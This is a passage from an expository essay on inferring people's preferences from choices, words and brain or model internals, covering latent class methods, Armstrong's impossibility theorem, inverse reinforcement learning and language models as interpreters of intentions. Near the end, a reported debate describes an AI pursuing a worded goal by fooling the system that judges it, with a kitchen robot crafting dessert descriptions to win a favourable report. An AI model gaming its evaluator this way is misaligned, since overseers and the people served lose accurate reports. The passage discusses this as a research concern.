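More kinds of preference require more channels. Allman and colleagues prove that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no channels (the brackets mean rounding up) are enough for r kinds, except for rare combinations of parameter values. Three or four kinds therefore require five channels by this formula, and eight require seven. The researcher must also know the number of kinds in advance.

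Even then, the data determine the classes but not their names. Allman and colleagues regard this as largely harmless in practice, and for many purposes it is. A biologist who has sorted bacteria into two species can call them A and B. But the host needs to know which class wants fruit, and so must again assume that some channel is more accurate than chance.

None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because independent errors, equal error rates and better-than-chance channels are all assumptions about the planner.

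### When words and choices go wrong together

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. Hui and Walter think it reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, though their own example of two skin tests doesn't obviously meet that condition. Choices and words come from the same person, who may want to look healthy in both, or may work out what to say from what they have just eaten.

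An extreme case shows what can happen. Suppose half of all diners want fruit and choices are 70 percent reliable. Everyone names whatever they took, so words are also 70 percent reliable. Their expressions are 80 percent reliable and err independently. The three-channel method then gives the following results:

| Channel | True reliability | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 70% | 100% |
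| Words | 70% | 100% |
| Expressions | 80% | 62% |

Because choices and words always agree, the method treats both as error-free and attributes every disagreement to errors in the expressions. It therefore rates the expressions, which are the most accurate channel, as the least accurate. Kruskal's condition holds here, so the answer is unique apart from the names of the classes, but it is wrong, and more data would only make the host more confident in it.

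Torrance's *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (1994) studies milder versions of this problem. When two tests tend to err together, both look more accurate than they are, and a third, independent test looks less accurate than it is. Statisticians can model the dependence, but this adds unknowns, so standard methods then need results from at least four tests.

The method also can't ensure that the classes reflect what people want. It finds whatever hidden difference would explain why the channels agree. If the host records a diner's order, their answer to a question and the food they photograph for their friends, the clearest difference between diners may be how much they care about looking healthy. The classes would then accurately measure that concern instead of what the diners want to eat.

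Evidence is better when it comes from sources that are unlikely to share a mistake. What a diner buys when alone, what they say to a stranger and how they look while eating probably have fewer errors in common than three remarks at one dinner. A spouse's opinion may not be independent evidence, since it may come largely from what the diner has said at home. If cake tempts the diner as much in an empty kitchen as at a buffet, a hundred purchases could all contain the same error.

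### Asking about beliefs instead of preferences

Economists often combine reports with choices without requiring people to report what they want. People say what they expect to happen, and the economist uses their choices to infer what they want. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues for this approach because many combinations of preferences and beliefs can explain the same choice. Economists usually handle this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds that assumption generally implausible, since people trying to learn the real probabilities face the same difficulties as economists.

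The ultimatum game illustrates the problem. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers some of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people value fairness.

Manski considers a selfish proposer, who cares only about their own payoff, and a fair one, who cares about both players' payoffs equally. He gives each of them three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance depends on the offer, and works out which offer maximizes their expected utility:

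| What the proposer believes about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for no money to 100% for half | K/4 | K/2 |
| Rises from 0% for no money to 100% for half | K/2 | K/2 |
| Rises from 0% for no money to 100% for all of it | K/2 | 2K/3 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, and two of those four are selfish. If the experimenter also asks what the proposer believes, an offer of half shows that a proposer with the top-row belief is fair and that one with the bottom-row belief is selfish. The report doesn't help when a proposer has the middle-row belief, because fair and selfish proposers with that belief make the same offer.

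The same problem arises outside the laboratory. A worker who saves a lot may be patient, or may expect the government to cut pensions. Koşar and O'Dea (2022) explain in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* that economists can separate patience from beliefs about pensions under weaker assumptions if they ask people what pension they expect.

Surveys also ask people to predict their own choices, such as whether they will still be working full-time after 62. Koşar and O'Dea treat such predictions as evidence of what people now think their best future choice will be. This seems reasonable for retirement but less so for dessert, because a weak-willed diner could correctly predict that they will take the cake tomorrow and still want to choose the fruit.

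Manski's method depends on people reporting their beliefs faithfully, which he mostly takes for granted, though he does review evidence on whether the reported beliefs are accurate. In one survey, workers gave the chance that various things would happen to them over the next year, and a year later a new sample reported what had happened. Expectations about losing a job or lacking health insurance were close to the real rates. But men on average put their chance of a burglary at 16 percent and women at 17 percent, while only 5 percent of men and 3 percent of women in the later sample reported one. Teenagers in another survey put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20 percent on average, when the historical rate was 0.4 percent.

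These comparisons don't quite test Manski's assumption. Someone who overestimates the risk of burglary and honestly reports that estimate still gives the economist the right data, because people buy locks according to the risk they believe in. A report that matches the real risk could come from someone repeating a figure from the news without believing it.

Beliefs about events are easier to check than preferences, because the events eventually happen or don't. Manski describes exam scoring rules that use this, so that students get the highest expected score by reporting their honest probabilities.

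Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, similarly use separate measures to study generosity. People repeatedly chose between two ways of splitting money with a partner and predicted what others would choose. The researchers estimated preferences from the choices and beliefs about others' preferences from the predictions. Choosers typically gave their own payoff about nine times as much weight as a stranger's. Having more than their partner also bothered them more than having less, whereas predictors had expected the opposite.

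Erratic predictions might mean that the predictor thinks the chooser is erratic, or that the predictor is careless. The games were too short to tell which, so Stanley and colleagues used a single number for both.

Asking people about their beliefs therefore makes their choices less ambiguous, but Manski's approach still assumes that people choose what maximizes their expected utility. If the diner correctly expects to regret the cake and takes it anyway, an economist using this method will infer that the cake was worth the regret.

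### A separate reliability for each kind of feedback

Robotics researchers combine different kinds of feedback more directly, by treating each as noisy evidence about the same reward function. Ghosal and colleagues, whose calibration method an earlier section described, argue that each kind needs its own β, which measures how consistently people pick the better option. Showing a robot what to do may be much harder than saying which of two routes is better. If so, a robot that uses the same β for both will give too much weight to the demonstrations or too little to the comparisons.

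The researchers tested this with seven people who guided a character through a grid. The controls for demonstrations were slippery, so people made mistakes, but they could compare two routes almost perfectly. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known goals. The researchers estimated β from four goals and used it to infer the fifth. With demonstrations, the estimate gave better results than the default value of 1, and with comparisons it was no worse. The benefit was particularly large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people is a very small sample, but the researchers' simulations gave similar results.

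The simulations also showed that which kind of feedback is more informative can depend on β, even when β is the same for both. Demonstrations were more informative when people rarely made mistakes, and comparisons were more informative when people made many. A careless demonstrator can take any of a huge number of routes, most of which reveal little about the goal, whereas a comparison can offer two routes whose differences make the choice between them informative. Similarly, a host may learn more about a careless guest's tastes by asking "cake or fruit?" than by watching them choose from a buffet of forty dishes.

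Estimating β can't always make up for a systematic bias. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and found that a fitted β worked no better than the default. The best value of β varied with the goal, so a value fitted in the calibration phase didn't transfer well to other goals. For simulated people who were extremely short-sighted, β was stable, but nearly every candidate reward function explained their behavior equally well.

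When the host combines choices with words in this way, the calculation multiplies two probabilities:

P(deed, words | R) = P(deed | R, β for deeds) × P(words | R, β for words).

This assumes that the two channels err independently given R. By fitting each β separately, the host can learn how noisy each channel is, but not whether the same impulse affects both.

### What unlimited evidence leaves open

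Reliability matters less as evidence accumulates, because independent slips average out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what would still be unknown if a researcher had unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. They group together all the reward functions that would generate the same data, since no amount of that data could tell them apart:

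| Unlimited evidence | What it can't determine about R |
|---|---|
| All the best actions of a perfectly rational person | Any change that leaves the best actions the same |
| Choices by a noisily rational person | How reward divides among the possible outcomes of an action, if the average is the same; and potential shaping |
| Error-free comparisons of short episodes | The scale of R, and in some settings everything except which rewards are zero and how they rank |
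| Noisily rational comparisons of short episodes | Only rewards for events that can't happen |

Potential shaping means adding a reward for arriving somewhere and taking it back on departure, with an adjustment for how much the person discounts the future. If a diner gains a point on entering the dining room and loses it on leaving, their best choices stay the same, so we can't tell from those choices whether the point exists. We can find out by asking them to compare short episodes, because an episode may end before they leave the room and lose the point.

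People's comparisons reveal more about their values when they sometimes make mistakes. Someone who always names the dessert they value more reveals only the order of their preferences. Someone who is noisily rational makes more mistakes when two desserts are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the desserts are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference relies on the exact form of the noise. It also requires knowing β, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option, because otherwise a change in β could cancel a change in the scale of the reward function R.

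They also prove that combining two channels always leaves less ambiguity than using either one alone if the channels are incomparable, meaning that each can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't. For example, suppose the diner's choices show that they prefer fruit to cake, but not by how much, and they honestly say how much they would pay for fruit but don't mention cake. Together, the choices and the answer put an upper limit on what the cake is worth to them, which neither could do alone.

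Skalse and colleagues find that most of the kinds of feedback they study leave similar ambiguities about people's values when people stay in the same environment. They suggest that observing people in several environments could remove more ambiguity than adding another kind of feedback. A host might therefore learn more by taking the diner to a different restaurant than by asking a second question at the first one.

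Their results about what the data determine assume that the model of behavior is right, and they acknowledge that such models rarely fit people perfectly. Suppose the diner both compares and chooses desserts by how tempting they look. Unlimited comparisons would then determine a reward function almost completely, and the diner's choices would confirm it, even if the diner would rather resist temptation.

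## Taking the assumptions from human judgment or from the brain

Suppose the diner sighs, takes the cake and jokes about having no willpower. Most of the other guests will conclude that the diner wanted to resist it. They must be relying on assumptions they happen to share, because they haven't solved the problem of separating values from errors. If the host could find out what those assumptions are, the host wouldn't have to invent any.

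Armstrong makes a similar point in *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, where Alice, the imaginary poker player, plays a hand against Bob, who seems very confident. Alice may want the money, or she may want to lose so that Bob will be in a good mood when she makes advances to him later. We would expect to find out which from how she responds when he flirts with her, or from what she tells her closest friends. Armstrong replies that there could still be an Alice who wants Bob but acts and talks in every situation just as a money-loving Alice would. We ignore this possibility because it doesn't fit our idea of what people are like. He therefore thinks inferring values is impossible in theory but manageable in practice, if a machine can learn that idea from us.

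*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* describes this shared judgment as a collection of "model fragments", which are passing thoughts about what someone wants or how sensibly they are acting, such as "he's being silly" or "I'm irrational around them". People often agree on them; most of us think, for example, that alcohol makes people less rational. The post suggests finding the fragments through expressions of regret and surprise, through statements made in circumstances where people tend to be truthful, or by looking directly at what goes on in someone's head. Researchers use their own model fragments to decide which circumstances to trust, as when they expect more honesty from a relaxed person confiding in a computer than from a worker on stage in front of the whole office.

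### Kasparov and the absent-minded loser

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a founder of inverse reinforcement learning, doubted that the theorem matters much in practice. He used the example of a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake.

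Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he himself had tried to lose at chess and failed. He wanted to encourage his young daughter without making it obvious, and sometimes he couldn't get her to see the trick he had left open. So people do sometimes win when they are trying to lose, and we recognize this from the context. Kasparov had $700,000 at stake. If he had played his daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars, we would interpret the same weak move differently. Both currencies are colored paper, and an observer who knew only the physical facts would have no reason to think one was worth more.

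Armstrong then tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, on both situations. He described Kasparov making the same poor queen move against Deep Blue and against a daughter he wanted to encourage, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to beat Deep Blue, but probably cared more about his daughter enjoying their game. Armstrong concluded that language models have learned our normative assumptions from human text, so they can supply these assumptions where behavior alone does not.

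A few questions with obvious answers are weak evidence for such a broad claim, though Armstrong claimed only that GPT-3 had some judgment and that its successors would have more. One reader got the same answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but got many different unhelpful answers from the original version. So the sensible answers may have depended on the people who gave the feedback and on what OpenAI asked them to reward, as well as on the text.

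### How text could fill the gap

Another reader suggested asking a language model how someone with a given goal would behave, rather than asking it what someone's goal is. Writers seldom state people's goals correctly, but they find it easier to describe what people do. The host could ask the model how a person who wants fruit would behave and how a person who wants cake would behave, then compare the answers with what the diner did.

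The missing assumption enters Armstrong and Mindermann's formula for how strongly behavior supports a reward function as a probability for each planner. A language model can estimate that support without listing any planners. Suppose the host has it write 100 dinners in which the diner wants fruit and 100 in which the diner wants cake. If the diner takes cake and says "I prefer fruit" in 12 of the first hundred and 4 of the second, then seeing a real diner do the same triples the odds that they want fruit.

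The theorem still holds, as Armstrong says, because novelists, diarists and advice columnists have supplied the probabilities. That may be good enough. But if writers enjoy describing dieters who give in to temptation, and leave out people who routinely overstate their love of fruit because they find them dull, the ratio will partly reflect what makes a good story. The reader who made the suggestion also worried that a person's real reward function may be too complicated to put into words, and then the model would have to describe people unlike any in its training text.

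### Tests of language models as interpreters

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested models in both directions. They first asked models to predict which of two gambles people would take, using 9,831 problems that people had already answered. They then showed models 47 choices between sets of candies and had them rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. For example, someone who gives up two candies to get one seems to like it more than someone who gives up one. A second version replaced the candies with electric shocks. These are the results for GPT-4o when it reasoned step by step:

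| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's predictions, and always taking the gamble with the higher average payout | 0.94 |
| People's actual choices, and always taking the gamble with the higher average payout | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's predictions, and people's actual choices | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o's rankings of preference, and people's rankings (candies) | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o's rankings of preference, and people's rankings (shocks) | 0.87 |

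GPT-4o predicted that people would choose much more consistently than they did. Its predictions came closer to people's actual choices when the researchers asked it what monkeys would choose. Yet it interpreted choices almost exactly as people do, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match how we expect each other to behave rather than how we actually behave.

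This partly supports Armstrong's proposal, since the models did learn an assumption that people share. But the same assumption leads to the wrong conclusion about the weak-willed diner.

The gamblers may not be irrational, though. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average, but may dislike risk. The researchers count this choice as an error, which is itself a normative assumption. They also ran the tests in spring 2024, on models that developers have since replaced.

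*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a plainer mistake. GPT-4o was told that people had chosen "28 Tenits over 26 Tanas", two unfamiliar currencies, and in every response it concluded that people prefer Tenits. But a person who valued the two currencies equally, or even valued Tanas slightly more, would also choose the 28 Tenits. Language models then favored options in the chosen currency about as strongly as they did when people really had preferred it.

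Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the language model a smaller job. It lists what else two people could have done and rates each action for how well it meets their goal, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. A separate model, which the researchers wrote out in full, then infers what the pair wanted. It assumes that people choose actions in proportion to

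reward − effort − risk × (1 − I)^γ,

where I is how intimate the relationship is, from 0 to 1, and γ controls how intimacy reduces discomfort. Suppose two people bite from the same burrito instead of fetching a knife, the risk is 4, and γ is 1. For a couple with an intimacy of 0.9, the discomfort is 0.4. For coworkers with an intimacy of 0.1, it is 3.6, so the coworkers must have been much keener on the burrito.

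The model captured people's inferences about desires and relationships in six experiments with 1,554 participants. Anyone can read the model's assumptions and object to them, which is harder when assumptions are spread through a language model. But the people in the stories were fictional, so the experiments could only test whether the model's inferences match those of human readers.

*AI and My Values* (2026) had a language model infer people's values from their casual chats, then compared its inferences with their own answers to a questionnaire. For achievement, the model matched the person's answer exactly 46 percent of the time and came within one point 79 percent of the time. For personal security, the figures were 24 and 59 percent. Random guessing on a six-point scale would be exactly right 17 percent of the time and within one point at most half the time, so the model did better than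 chance on security, but not by much. One participant laughed at the evidence it gave for their attitude to wealth. Some of the mismatches may be the participants' errors, because the questionnaire is also a verbal report.

*Whose Values?* (2025) asked people which values they saw in social media posts. Their judgments correlated only weakly, at about 0.20 on average. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on posts where readers had mostly agreed, and its correlation with individual readers was 0.29, about what the averaged judgments of eight or more readers achieve. The trained model is therefore a good guide to what a crowd of readers would think, but not necessarily to what the writers valued. The low agreement between readers also suggests that shared assumptions settle less than the Kasparov case might lead us to expect.

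### Adopting the writers' judgments

Using a language model therefore replaces the host's assumptions with those of the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers. This is often an improvement, since millions of writers have known more kinds of people than any one host. But it doesn't correct mistakes the writers share. For instance, a model trained on the books of the alien visitor's species would have confirmed her belief that people are most sincere in public.

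Armstrong raises two further worries. A language model works with descriptions, so it could write well about "human flourishing" without meaning what we mean by those words. Even we have no definition of them that covers every future situation, so a machine would have to extend them to unfamiliar cases as we would.

One reader thought neither worry was serious. The reader argued that "dogs are mammals" appears in text more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so a model that learns the patterns of language also learns about the world. The reader also expected natural concepts to extend to new cases fairly easily. Armstrong answered that the danger comes from pursuing a goal stated in words. A machine told to ensure human flourishing could let the meaning of those words drift toward something much easier to achieve. The reader replied that this could happen only if the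 system pursuing the goal also controlled the system interpreting it. Armstrong said that even if the two were separate, the first could try to fool the second.

Suppose a kitchen robot's goal is for a language model to report that the diner is happy with dessert. The robot could serve what the diner wants, or it could find a description of the dessert that always gets a favorable report. Such a description could mislead the language model even if it understands "happy" perfectly well, so the reader's point about dogs doesn't remove this danger. Another reader observed that people already mean different things by "flourishing". When people use a word differently, a machine can't learn from text which meaning to extend to unfamiliar cases.

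### Looking inside

The theorem is about an observer who knows everything a person would do but nothing about how the person comes to do it. Armstrong calls this black-box knowledge. An observer with white-box knowledge also knows the algorithm that produces the behavior, but only as if stepping through a program in which every name has been replaced with a random string. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels showing which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions.

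*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* illustrates the difference with short programs for Alice's poker hand. She estimates her chance of winning as

a × h₁(her cards and the board) + (1 − a) × h₂(Bob's behavior),

where h₁ assumes that Bob's cards are random, h₂ judges from how he is acting, and a is how much weight she gives h₁. She then either calls, which means paying to stay in the hand, or folds. Suppose her cards are good, so h₁ is 90 percent, but Bob's confidence makes h₂ only 20 percent:

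| Alice's rule | a | Her estimate | What she does | What she seems to want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call if the estimate is above ½ | 1 | 90% | Calls | To win, and she expects to |
| Call if the estimate is above ½ | 0 | 20% | Folds | To win, but she expects to lose |
| Call if the estimate is below ½ | 1 | 90% | Folds | To lose, but she expects to win |
| Call if the estimate is below ½ | 0 | 20% | Calls | To lose, and she expects to |

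The programs in the top and bottom rows make the same call for opposite reasons. Someone can tell them apart by reading the programs, but not from the call alone.

But that reading relies on the labels. We know that h₂ falls when Bob acts confidently, but we can't tell from the program whether h₂ is an estimate of Alice's chance of winning. If Alice thinks Bob is bluffing, a low h₂ could mean she expects his cards to be poor. In the bottom row, she would then be calling because she expects to win.

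The post suggests looking at how h₂ connects to everything else. If h₂ rises both after Alice beats a confident Bob and when her cards are better, it is probably an estimate of her chance of winning. Armstrong thinks that when a program is detailed enough and deals well enough with the real world, only a few sets of labels will make sense.

He applies the same idea to Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick the right card. Bob says "Aquatic", meaning "Dolphin", and Alice picks "New York". Her guesses get worse as she learns more about how Bob connects words. She might be trying to help and failing, or sabotaging the game. If the faulty part of her program belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she thinks about Bob, it seems reasonable to conclude that she is trying to understand him and failing. A host would like to be able to draw a similar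 conclusion about a diner who keeps taking cake.

### Whether a brain contains preferences

Simplicity helps an observer infer an algorithm from behavior, because a short program that fits the behavior is often close to the real one. Armstrong argues that it doesn't help the observer label the algorithm's parts. The simplest labeling may call nearly everything in the diner's head "action selection" and apply "preferences" only to a connection that carries nothing of interest, which is equivalent to the planner that ignores its input.

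One reader disagreed, arguing that an observer who wants a short description has a reason to separate preferences from the rest. When hockey teams switch ends for the second period, an observer who has described each team's aim separately from its skills needs to change only the aim, while other observers have to describe the play again from the beginning. Armstrong replied that the best division for keeping a description short probably isn't the best one for identifying preferences, but he agreed that the idea is worth investigating. The example does seem to show that simplicity can favor some separation between aims and abilities, but not that this separation would classify a craving for cake correctly.

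Another reader raised a more basic objection. Perhaps no part of the program corresponds to preferences. The program may have parameters a, b, c and d, while

preferences = f(a, b, c, d),

where f is a function that only onlookers compute. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a robot or a person, and said that some interpretations are still clearer or more useful than others.

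Despite this objection, there could still be a fact about what the diner wants. The diner's brain could determine it even if no scan could point to the place, just as a car's parts determine where its center of gravity is although no part is the center of gravity. But physicists agree on how to calculate a center of gravity. Researchers would have to choose f, and two reasonable choices might extract a preference for fruit and a preference for cake from the same brain.

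Armstrong suggests taking f from people as well, by finding out how they model each other. A critic asked why the methods people use to infer each other's values should be easier to extract than the values themselves. Armstrong answered that learning the methods would let us infer anyone's values, not just one person's. The critic replied that this might save work later, but that the methods are just as ambiguous as the values to begin with. The methods may also be wrong. If I think the diner wants cake, but would change my mind after reflection, a machine that copies my present judgment will copy my mistake.

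Armstrong conceded that the methods are no easier to extract, but didn't think either task was hopeless. He provisionally defined a momentary preference as a judgment of better or worse that a person makes within their own mental model of a situation. The theorem doesn't rule out finding these judgments inside the brain, because two people who behave identically can still make different ones. The critic found this definition usefully specific but pointed out that it leaves further choices open. When the host imagines what the diner would enjoy, the host's brain contains the diner's likes as well as the host's own, and a researcher has to tell them apart. The critic also predicted that most neuroscientists would doubt that anyone could do this within ten years, but was still more optimistic about this approach than about any other.

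Brain imaging shows a little about how people handle concepts and images, but Armstrong admitted that reading values this way was still close to science fiction. Researchers can look inside language models much more easily. Okcu and colleagues inferred their maze-playing agent's preferences from its moves, and estimated its beliefs about its surroundings from its internal activity and its own reports. They also intervened on its reasoning and internal states. They knew the maze completely, so they could check the agent's beliefs against it, but they had no similar way to check its preferences.

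### Recovering values that researchers assigned

If researchers assign an agent its values, they do have something to check. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, used the language model Llama 3.1-8B to play characters exploring a dungeon in a text game. A prompt gave each character one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems". These came from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which classifies characters as good, neutral or evil and as lawful, neutral or chaotic, so they are closer to moral values than to beliefs about facts. The researchers trained other programs on labeled records of play, then tested whether those programs could identify the motive and belief system behind new ones:

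| | Random guessing | Characters played by Llama 3.1-8B | Characters played by three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | 25% | 98–100% | 59–64% |
| Belief system | 11% | At most 34% | 11–22% |

Motives were easy to identify because a character who wants wealth keeps picking up treasure. Moral outlook was harder because different outlooks can lead to the same act. A character may help a stranger out of compassion, because the rules require it, or to keep things in balance. Betrayal has fewer explanations, and the programs identified chaotic evil characters 59 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for lawful neutral ones.

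The records included some speech, since the characters asked questions about their surroundings. Asking "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?" reveals an interest in wealth. Adding these questions, along with many more moral dilemmas, raised one type of program's accuracy on belief systems only from 19 to 23 percent. Starace and Soule suggest that asking characters to explain their decisions might work better.

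The labels supply the information that, according to the theorem, behavior lacks, so nobody had to state an assumption about the planner. What a program learns from the labels may not apply to a different population, as the last column shows. The program put 99 percent of one other model's records under lawful good.

The researchers also made the task much easier by keeping only records in which the character mostly chose the actions designed for its profile. They would usually have excluded a character that was told to seek safety but kept rushing into danger, like the weak-willed diner who keeps taking cake. The near-perfect result for motives therefore shows only that behavior reveals the motives of characters who act on them.

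Even among the remaining records, some labels may be wrong. One chaotic evil character, offered power over helpless prisoners, reported the abuse to the authorities, and the scoring system rated this 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character's profile. Starace and Soule think Llama's safety training may explain such choices. As with the models that chose condos for Macbeth, we know what the researchers asked for, but that may not be what the model values.

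*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for agents that make mistakes. It uses language-model agents' choices in strategic games to estimate both what the agents value and how reliably they act on it. The preferences the agents expressed when asked separately didn't consistently account for how they played. Estimating values and errors together improved predictions, and the estimates from one game helped to predict choices in another. But the paper acknowledges that these results don't show there is only one way to separate the two.
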